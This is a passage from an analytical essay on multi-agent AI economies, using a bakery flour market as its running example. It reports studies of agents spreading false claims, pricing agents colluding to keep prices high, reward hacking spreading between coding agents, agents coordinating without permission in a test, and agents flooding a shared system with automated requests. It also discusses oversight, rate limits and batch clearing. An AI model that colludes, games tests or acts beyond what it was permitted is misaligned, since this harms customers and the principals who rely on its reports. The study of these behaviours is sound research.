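False beliefs can also spread through a mixed group. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, where 27 agents from several developers work on shared goals. They once offered a charity a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and received a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that the charity's staff used it to check more than 100 million possible recipients. Kozobarich observed that the agents came to treat agreement among several of them as evidence.

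In Guo and colleagues' test, mixed groups were less stable than all-GPT-4 or all-Claude 3 groups but more stable than all-Llama 3 groups. The mixed groups answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% for the single-model groups, so mixing models brought a wider range of skills.

None of this evidence separates the effect of different models from that of different principals, which probably matters more. The Village agents had one organiser and a common goal. Anthropic's three agents with contradictory orders came closest to having different principals, but each faced two copies of itself. A truce required all three to agree, so one older model that kept fighting could have prevented it, as could a principal who told an agent never to give way.

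## Coalitions against customers, rivals and the agents' own principals

Agents in a coalition collude when they cooperate at the expense of outsiders or of their own principals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion more loosely, as any cooperation in an undesired manner. That definition doesn't specify who is harmed, but the remedy depends on who it is.

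Customers lose if the agents of Alder, Birch and Cedar use their ten minutes together to agree on the price of a loaf. Rivals lose if the three agents buy all the mill's flour so that a fourth bakery, Dogwood, can't bake. The bakers lose if their agents all make up quotes from other mills to make it look as if they got a good price.

Agents can also harm rivals without any deal between firms. Lexgo's *Agentic AI* warns that agents in a closed system could systematically favour services from the company that runs it, and suggests regulators could require such agents to be neutral.

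### When a joint order becomes a buyers' cartel

The flour order can be lawful even though it costs the mill money. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that EU regulators have traditionally accepted that joint buying often helps competition, because small firms can then get terms like those of their larger rivals.

Members of a buyers' cartel, by contrast, coordinate how each will buy but don't negotiate with the supplier together, according to Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023*. The three agents are buying jointly if they openly place one order, but they have formed a cartel if they secretly agree that none will pay more than 90 cents and then approach the mill separately.

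Exchanging sensitive information outside a genuine joint purchase can also count as a buyers' cartel. The swap of flour quotes between Alder's and Birch's agents looks more innocent than the joint order, but may therefore be riskier.

Even genuine joint buying can restrict competition if the buyers are powerful. Crowell & Moring's *Getting Ready For a Group Discount* describes a "soft safe harbor" for groups whose combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Three bakeries buy a tiny share of a country's flour but could easily sell a third of a small town's bread. Their order could still be legal above 15%, but they would have to look more closely at its effects.

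Joint buyers also have to avoid exchanging sensitive details such as volumes and purchase prices, according to Bird & Bird. Agents that begin by telling one another how much flour they need would be disclosing their volumes. They could instead send their quantities to a program that reveals only the total.

### Why identical goods should sell near cost

Suppose two mills sell the same flour, which each produces for 80 cents a kilo. Customers buy 10,000 kilos a day from whichever mill is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. If both charge $1.00, each makes a profit of $1,000 a day. If one drops its price to 99 cents, it gets all the customers and makes $1,900.

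The other mill can then go to 98 cents, and so on. At 81 cents each mill earns only $50, but a further cut would leave it with no profit, so the price stops there. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Two sellers are enough to bring the price almost down to cost if each decides alone and thinks only about today's sales.

Sellers that compete every day may choose not to undercut each other, because a price cut today can start a price war tomorrow. If both mills expect retaliation, they may keep their prices at $1.00 without discussing it.

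### What pricing agents have done

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. They learned to keep prices high and to punish a price cut with several periods of low prices. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful that firms would use them.

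Language models removed the need for that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents couldn't exchange messages, yet they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

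Prices were too high under both versions of the instructions, which differed only slightly in wording. Prices were clearly lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. When the instructions only repeated the aim of making a profit, the two firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both would have earned.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents avoided cutting prices. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again, and it set substantially higher prices. The researchers have since found similar results with GPT-5.2, so the behaviour is not limited to one older model.

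In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which such agents could also talk to each other. Between three and eight agents played a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned the others against a price war and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would also divide up the market.

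Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this matching as collusion too. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because two mills that had cut their prices to 81 cents would also match. The matched price would also have to stay well above cost, and Anthropic does not give the price level.

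*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in an Andon Labs test involving a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Agents don't always collude, even when they run on the same model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where undercutting is most profitable. Agents that chose a price every period after reading the full record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and every so often set the odds of charging each possible price. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards cost.

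When the two kinds met, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other sold just below it. The first would then briefly cut its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost. A regulator looking for steady, identical prices would miss this pattern.

Sellers' profits also depend on which model they use. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers that did not communicate, using the cheapest models from four providers. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72 to 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and all-DeepSeek markets captured 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge.

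Mixing the models didn't reliably restore competition. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened at the highest price and pulled the others' prices up, but in mixed markets DeepSeek took the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A mill whose agent leads prices upward may therefore mostly enrich its rivals.

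### Can a brief cartel hold?

There is a good argument that short-lived coalitions make poor cartels. Nothing deters a member from cheating if the coalition will end before the others can punish it.

As with the weekly swap of flour quotes, the threat of retaliation works only if the discount factor d is high enough, but in a cartel the number of sellers matters too. Suppose n mills share the profit equally, and a cheat can take nearly all of it once before a permanent price war begins. Cheating then doesn't pay if

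d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two mills need a d of at least 0.5, and five need 0.8.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
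| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The impatient pairs behaved as the argument predicts. Larger groups also had trouble colluding, apart from the jump at three agents. Collusion was also weaker when one agent had less access to market data than the other, with prices only 7% above the competitive level. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they told their agents to care less about later profits, so such an instruction is not a dependable safeguard.

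The argument is also weaker for real firms than it looks. A coalition may last ten minutes, but its principals stay in business for years. If a mill's agent breaks a price agreement this morning, the other mills can undercut that mill next week, using new agents if necessary. This threat depends on the firms meeting again, which sellers in a small market usually do.

Even strangers could use a deposit in place of the missing punishment. In the two-mill example, undercutting brings an extra $900 on the first day, so a mill would keep a one-day agreement if breaking it meant losing a deposit of more than $900. No court would enforce a price-fixing contract, but an automatic escrow program might pay out anyway. The program would need a reliable record of prices, which a public listings board provides.

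A brief cartel is fragile when its members are strangers with no deposits, and much less fragile when they are neighbours in the same trade. The number of sellers may matter less if they can talk. Anthropic's groups of up to eight agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds, whereas Keppo and colleagues' five agents, which did not communicate, never sustained high prices. The two tests used different models and markets, though, so communication may not explain the whole difference.

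### High prices without an agreement

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, but agents may reach the same prices without agreeing. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 applies only if firms acted together. Similar prices are not enough to prove this, since each firm may have chosen its price independently.

Courts therefore look for further signs of an agreement. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists a motive to fix prices, behaviour against a firm's own interests, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy. If the sellers in Anthropic's test had been companies, the minimum prices they agreed in the private channel would have been strong evidence, and the matching through a public board much weaker evidence, even if customers had paid just as much.

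In the Third Circuit case, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the hotels sent private data on room prices and occupancy to the same software, which used the combined data to recommend rates. They also alleged that the software's clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the complaint because it saw no agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026, so the case can continue, but no court has yet found that the hotels broke the law.

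It was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels. Holland & Knight (2026) still see a consensus emerging that claims tend to survive only if competitors allegedly pooled confidential data through the software. That test would cover two mills that feed their order books into one pricing service, but not two agents that read each other's public prices.

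The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, also focuses on data. Since November 2025, RealPage has had to use rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad stressed that the settlement does not ban pricing algorithms in general.

Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust work, also addressed AI agents that coordinate on a principal's behalf. He argued that intent lies with the people who decide to contribute to such a system and rely on it. On his view, a mill owner who sends an agent to fix prices is no safer from prosecution than one who phones a rival to do it. The owner's intent is harder to establish if he only asked the agent for the highest long-run profit, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ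 signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* points out that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms.

California has gone further, at least on paper, with AB 325, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm". Its definition, as quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, is a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its recommendations.

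The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but need not rule out that the firms acted independently, as the California Legislature explains in its analysis of the bill. But a violation still requires conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that wasn't already illegal, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms*. Two mills whose agents follow each other's prices without communicating could still avoid liability.

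European law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so regulators can pursue more kinds of conduct. In the Eturas case, travel agencies on a shared booking system could be liable without an explicit agreement unless they publicly distanced themselves or reported the matter, according to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*. This is a problem for a baker whose agent receives an illegal proposal and finishes talking before the baker hears of it. The agent should refuse, save the message and tell the baker.

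The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on agents that start colluding by themselves. The European Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has said that this risk calls for "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that an investigation would have to check more than a model's instructions, since the same model can compete or collude depending on what data it receives and how it sets prices.

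### Cheating the agents' own principals

Agents can also act together against the wishes of the people they work for. The evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission during a test in which they should have been working in isolation.

Such behaviour can spread without anyone proposing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out how cheating passes between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. A cheating agent deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

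In some experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually marked as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which gave these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose record showed only honest work | 4% |
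| In a team whose record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| Cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rates come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is very large. When a cheat was accepted, other agents seem to have learned both how to pass and that they could get away with it. When it was rejected, they could still learn the method, which may be why a third of them cheated even though the reviewer had done its job almost perfectly.

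Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours but no marks. One agent in each network cheated from the start. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Honest agents could slow this down. When they posted warnings in the networks, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. The timing of a warning mattered. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record hadn't marked the cheat, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted.

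Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but a new agent given only their notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual. In the networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

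These agents made no deal with one another, so the result is closer to silent price matching than to a pact. They also all worked on code for the same experimenter, so it doesn't show how agents with different principals would behave. Still, a shared market record could have a similar effect. Suppose each baker requires three quotes for every purchase, but the software checks only that there are three. If Birch's agent gets an order approved with two made-up quotes and Alder's agent can see this in the record, Alder's agent may do the same, and both bakers would pay too much.

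Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. A baker could do much the same by occasionally phoning one of the mills to confirm its quote before the order is recorded as a success.

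## What machine speed changes

A baker who phones a mill to check a quote needs a few minutes, and by then the agents may be negotiating different terms. How much the terms have changed depends on how fast the agents bargain, which varies greatly.

### From millionths of a second to minutes

On stock exchanges, programs trade in millionths of a second. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examines races in which several programs try to seize the same opportunity at almost the same moment. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed companies, had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

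Language models are far slower. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives response times for a leading OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra. The wait depends on how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning setting | Seconds before the answer begins | Most messages in ten minutes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 195 |
| Medium | 5.9 | 102 |
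| High | 36.7 | 16 |
| Extra high | 96.5 | 6 |
| Maximum | 200.4 | 3 |

Even at the lowest setting, more than 300,000 trading races could fit into the wait for one answer. Some models are quicker. In the *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report*, a summer 2026 speed test on Amazon's cloud, Llama 4 Maverick began its answers after 0.38 seconds on average. But the fastest models are usually the smallest, so a bakery that wants a quick agent may have to accept a less clever one.

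Messages also cost money. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, reading 2,000 tokens of conversation and writing a 100-token message costs 2.5 cents, not counting any reasoning. Six hundred such messages would cost $15, a tenth of what the three bakeries hope to save on flour.

People are slower still. If the agents exchange an offer every five seconds and Alder's baker needs two minutes to approve one, the agents exchange another 24 in the meantime, and the offer the baker approves may no longer be open. If the agents wait for approval every time, they can exchange only four offers in ten minutes instead of 120.

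Other parts of a deal don't speed up. The van still has to cross town, and a mill that sells on credit may want to hear from the bakery's bank first. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar limits in science and robotics: experiments use up materials and sometimes need the consent of human subjects, and a robot can be in only one place at a time. If bargaining takes ten minutes and delivery four hours, bargaining ten times faster shortens the whole deal by less than 4%. Speed matters more for things that agents can deliver themselves, such as data or computing time.

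### The case for high-frequency negotiation

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think people may come to want faster and faster bargaining. They use the term high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading, for bargaining between agents that is too fast and frequent for people to follow each exchange. In their scenario, most people have an assistant that negotiates for them. Each person wants the best possible deal, and so has a reason to want an assistant that negotiates more.

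In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way on some of its user's wishes in return for a payment, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. Few people would haggle over such a small concession, but an assistant could do it many times a day. The researchers suggest that the extra computing could be seen as effort put into finding out what people want and building agreement among them.

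The case for using machine speed to run more negotiations is stronger than the case for using it to make faster offers within each one. When both sides speed up, they split the gain much as before, as bargaining theory predicts. A faster agent can reach a scarce item first, but whoever would otherwise have got it then loses out. If competing bakeries all buy faster agents, they may all pay more and still reach scarce items in the same order as before.

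Tomašev and colleagues expect the gains to be uneven, because some people will have better models, more computing power and better information. A small advantage in each deal adds up when agents deal often. In Project Deal, the stronger model improved the price by roughly $2.50 a deal. At that rate, someone whose agent made 20 deals a week would be about $2,600 a year better off than a neighbour with the weaker model. The money could then pay for an even better agent, and the neighbour might never notice the difference.

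### How far the comparison with trading holds

The market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares, is typical of fast trading. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes a market where all contracts with the same expiry date are identical, everyone trades on one electronic platform, and nobody sees who they are trading with. Traders settle in cash, so there is nothing to deliver. A trading program has little to decide besides price and quantity. The bakeries' agents also have to find out whether Birch is a real bakery, which flour it needs and who will be in when the van comes, and these questions slow the bargaining more than the network does.

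The E-mini platform fills the orders with the best prices first and rewards speed by filling the earliest first among orders at the same price. Negotiating agents don't have to follow such a rule, but many behave as if they did. Bansal and colleagues found that the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn of an arms race for response speed. Better models could end that race, because the advantage comes from the agents' bias toward early responses rather than from how the market works. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, requires a model to pass a check for this bias before it tries to measure the model's preferences.

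Outdated offers are a danger in both settings. When news changes what a share is worth, the fastest traders can accept other people's old prices before the owners withdraw them, which traders call sniping. A mill's agent that keeps a 90-cent offer open for one minute takes the same risk. If the price of wheat jumps after ten seconds, a fast buyer can accept the offer before the mill's agent has processed the news. The mill can protect itself by charging all buyers slightly more, including those who don't snipe.

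Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the average race in share trading is worth only about half the smallest possible price step, but that all such races together are worth around $5 billion a year worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Races between negotiating agents might be less concentrated, since any small business can rent a fast model.

An exchange also has an operator that can see every order and stop the market, and this power mattered a great deal in 2010.

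### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The regulators' official report, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, describes the following sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already jumpy and buyers were becoming scarce, a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
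2. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. Some of them bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which passed the pressure on to the share market.
3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling fast. The remaining orders to buy came to less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. An auction then set a new starting price, and the E-mini began to recover.
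5. Many individual securities went on falling, partly because small investors had left standing instructions to sell if prices dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
6. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the fall.

The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points during the day of the May 2010 flash crash, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

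This could happen without anyone intending a crash. The fund's program sold faster when trading was busier. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even if much of the extra volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to each other.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, which the program sold in just over two minutes on average. They also found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so the crash did not depend on a sudden change in their strategy.

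Something similar could happen in a flour market. Suppose a hotel chain's agent is told to buy a tenth of whatever flour was sold in the last minute. The mills' agents raise prices when flour sells quickly, and the bakeries' agents buy early when prices rise. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they can push the price up for an hour even with no shortage of wheat.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

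A simpler failure of this kind occurred when Anthropic asked several agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up small background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

The language models could not have sent messages that quickly themselves, but they wrote programs that did. A model's response time therefore does not limit how fast an agent can act. Alder's agent might take five seconds to consider an offer while a program it wrote requests a new price from the mill every few milliseconds.

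Agents have a reason to send extra requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a minute, and the system picks one request at random. Each agent has a 10% chance. An agent that sends two requests raises its chance to 2 in 11, or 18%. When all ten send two, each is back at 10% and the system has twice as many requests to read. The agents can keep adding requests until the system does little except read them.

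People might have fallen into the same trap, but probably not all at once, as copies of one model tend to. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it cautions that this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A forum would do little about traders who flood exchanges on purpose to slow their rivals.

### Asking a person

The most obvious safeguard is to require a person's approval for deals above a threshold, so that small deals can go ahead at full speed. Alder's baker might let the agent spend up to $500 per order without approval. The joint order, at $450 per bakery, would go through, but so would ten orders of $450 each, so the baker also needs a daily limit. For larger orders, the mill has to keep its offers open long enough for someone to answer.

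*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and keep asking for permission to continue. People grow tired and click yes. Over time they also lose practice at the work itself and become less able to spot a bad decision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, observing that the better a machine runs by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

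Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make matters worse. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, a model may learn to write confident summaries that a tired person will accept. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Their evidence on the loss of skills is stronger, but it comes from other researchers' studies of automation, chatbots and coding assistants, not of negotiating agents.

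Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts and expects someone to authorise it. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem, but people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it is explained. The third is that well-aligned models will need no supervision. The researchers see no evidence of this yet, and current safety rules still require oversight.

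Some of their remedies would suit a bakery. The agent could present one finished deal for review instead of 24 offers. The baker could write down a fair price before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. A supplier could plant an occasional false quote to check whether the baker is still paying attention. All of this takes time, and people may dislike it. Monitoring how carefully employees review an agent's work is also a form of surveillance.

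European law relies on human oversight too. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's oversight duties ill-suited to systems that are meant to run mostly without people. The obligations for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Rate limits and halts

A rate limit needs no human attention. If each agent in Anthropic's experiment could have sent only one request every ten seconds, the total would have fallen from 2.4 million requests to about 8,000. But a rate limit also delays agents with urgent jobs. A principal can get around it by running 300 agents, so the limit has to apply to each principal rather than each agent, which requires a reliable way to identify principals.

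A small fee per request might work better. At a hundredth of a cent each, the flood of requests would have cost the agents about $2 per accepted job, while an agent that made five requests would pay almost nothing. Agents can now make payments that small.

A halt is for emergencies that a limit has failed to prevent. The E-mini's pause seems to have worked. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the contract reopened at 1056.75 points and rose by more than 40 points within three minutes. But the pause covered only one market, and many shares kept falling. Regulators' advisers also thought that a five-second pause could be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

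Language-model agents would need a pause longer than five seconds, because GPT-6 Astra at its medium setting takes longer than that to begin answering. A pause of several minutes would give the models and perhaps some people time to think, but it would also take up much of the time a ten-minute coalition exists. If the bakeries bargain over private channels, there may be nobody who can pause all the negotiations at once.

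Tomašev and colleagues propose supervision in three layers. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Other automated systems could freeze an account or a transaction while they gathered information, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. This would save human attention, but a false alarm at four in the morning could leave Alder without flour. An overseer that runs on the same model as the agents might also miss mistakes because it shares their flaws.

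### Clearing offers in batches

Halts deal with a race for speed after it has got out of hand. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed removing the reason to race by having exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together at a single price. An order that arrived at the start of the interval would have no advantage over one that arrived at the end. The auction that reopened the E-mini after its five-second pause worked in much the same way.

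Batches also protect against sniping. Suppose a buyer's agent is a tenth of a second faster than the mill's agent, and the market clears every ten seconds. When news breaks, the mill's agent normally has time to withdraw its old price before the next clearing. It is too late only if the news arrives in about the last tenth of a second, which happens roughly 1% of the time. Even then, several buyers who want the cheap flour have to outbid one another. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would cut the cost of liquidity, a measure of the cost of trading shares, by 17%.

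In a flour market, the gain could come mainly from making agents wait for all the offers before choosing. Say three mills offer flour at 95, 92 and 90 cents a kilo, and the most expensive mill replies first. An agent that takes the first offer pays $25 more for 500 kilos than one that waits for all three. The market should also shuffle the offers before releasing them, because models can be sensitive to the order of a list.

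Batching works badly when agents differ greatly in speed. A ten-second interval shuts out a model that reasons for 37 seconds, while a one-minute interval leaves the bakeries only ten rounds. That limit might help when coalitions keep breaking up and re-forming, since they could do so at most ten times. Offers that differ in more than price are also hard to clear in a batch. To a baker, a mill that delivers at four and one that delivers at noon are offering different products, and a proposal to share $150 among three bakeries has no single market price.

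### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues also consider keeping agents' dealings partly apart from the human economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. It may arise by design or by accident, and it may be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. If it arises by accident and has no barriers, it amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy.

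One possible barrier is a special currency for agents. If their market crashed, the authorities could suspend its exchange for dollars while they looked for the cause. People's savings would be safer, though anyone who needed to convert the currency would have to wait. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of currency, so that a richer person's agent could not outbid the rest just by having more to spend. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more skilfully.

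A completely sealed market would be useless, because the mill wants dollars and the bakeries want flour. But every connection that makes the market useful can also let problems spread beyond it. The proposal therefore suits some tasks better than others. Tomašev and colleagues recommend narrow trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or sharing water in a farming district, where organisers can decide who takes part.

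Separating agents from the economy at large would be much harder. No single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on everyone's choices. Each bakery may agree that agents should trade behind a barrier, but it gains by sending its own agent straight to the mill to get the discount. If enough bakeries do this, the barrier protects nobody, and those that stayed behind it have missed the discount. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this collective-action problem and expect that, without deliberate coordination, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

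## The argument that cheap negotiation will make such dealings common

Those who expect a large agent economy usually argue that agents will make deals cheap to arrange. Their argument draws on two ideas of the economist Ronald Coase, one about why companies exist and one about how neighbours can settle disputes.

### Coase's two ideas

Alder could hire a delivery driver each morning, but it would have to find out who was free and what they charged, then agree on terms for the day. Most bakeries employ a driver instead. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) explains such choices by the cost of using the market. Economists now call the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them "transaction costs". An employment contract replaces many small deals with one, in which the driver agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

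Running a firm has costs too, because managers find it harder to run many different activities well. In Coase's account, a firm takes on tasks until doing one more in-house would cost as much as paying an outsider to do it. If outside deals get cheaper and nothing else changes, firms should shrink.

Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) considers a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. Adding a third animal to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. Suppose that animal would earn the rancher $2. A rancher who has to pay for the damage won't keep it. If the rancher doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer $2.50 to have it removed, and the rancher will accept. If the animal earned $4 instead, the rancher would keep it in both cases. So the law affects who pays, but not the size of the herd.

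This works only if bargaining is free, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. Removing the third animal produces a net gain of $1. If the deal costs more than that to arrange, a rancher who isn't liable keeps the animal and the farmer loses the crops.

### From Coase to coalitions

The argument about agents has four steps:

1. Transaction costs are largely the cost of human effort.
2. Agents can do most of this work for very little.
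3. When deals cost less to arrange, organisations make more of them with one another.
4. Temporary coalitions will therefore do work that standing firms do now, or that nobody does.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe transaction costs as "often costs of human labor" and expect agents to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. People want to finish haggling because their time is scarce, but an agent can start earlier, hold many talks at once and keep them going. It could, for example, start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Agents would also take on jobs that nobody would bother with today.

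Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, applies Coase's second idea to everyday harms. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a family has a child with asthma, and its agent sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route. If the detour costs $3, the truck pays to drive through when the households on the street ask for $2 in total, and takes the detour when they ask for $5. No driver would stop to negotiate this with every household, but agents could do it in the background.

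The idea has also reached public research funding. In a programme thesis for ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI "is collapsing" transaction costs.

### Costs that have little to do with effort

Some deals fail no matter how little effort negotiating takes. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when each side hides what an object is worth to it, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale. Distrust can also prevent a deal, even when both sides know what it is worth to each of them.

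Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else had any use for it. Once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer $1,000, and the seller would be better off accepting than getting nothing. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product, even though adapting it would create a net gain of $4,000.

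The table compares the agents with people who played the same kind of game for money in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. The comparison is rough because the studies used different stakes and set-ups.

| Contract | Pairs of people in which the seller adapted | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |

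Sending messages took the agents almost no effort under all three contracts, but when the buyer made the offer, the sellers adapted only if the buyer could not go back on the price. Without that protection, the agents missed deals that many people made. When the seller made the offer, every seller adapted even without a contract.

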